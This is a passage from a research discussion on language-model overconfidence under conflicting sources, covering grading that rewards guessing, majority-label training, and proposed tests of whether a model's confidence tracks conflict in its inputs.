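Of the theory's four possible causes, grading that rewards guessing has the most support from these remedies, because even a little training on when to decline changed models' behaviour. None of these studies tested this cause directly by training identical models under different grading systems.

The results on human labels limit what decoding can explain. Training on majority labels removes the minority's share of the labels, and no decoding method can recover it. For language models, which learn from individual documents, a simple test would be to show users the second most probable answer with its probability and check whether they then judge disputed questions better.

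None of these remedies tests the loss of source information on its own. Jain and colleagues' models write traces that rate the quality of each source, but the researchers did not train a version that left out only those ratings. None of the remedies tests the absence of a penalty for inconsistency either.

Researchers also need to measure whether a model's confidence reflects conflict in its inputs, separately from whether its answers are accurate. Enlarging a model, guiding a classifier with language, using ConflictScore to prompt a revision and altering attention heads can all make a model give the preferred answer more often. To test whether these remedies also make its confidence reflect the conflict better, researchers could take questions on which the top answer stays the same, and compare the model's confidence and its mentions of the conflict before and after the change.
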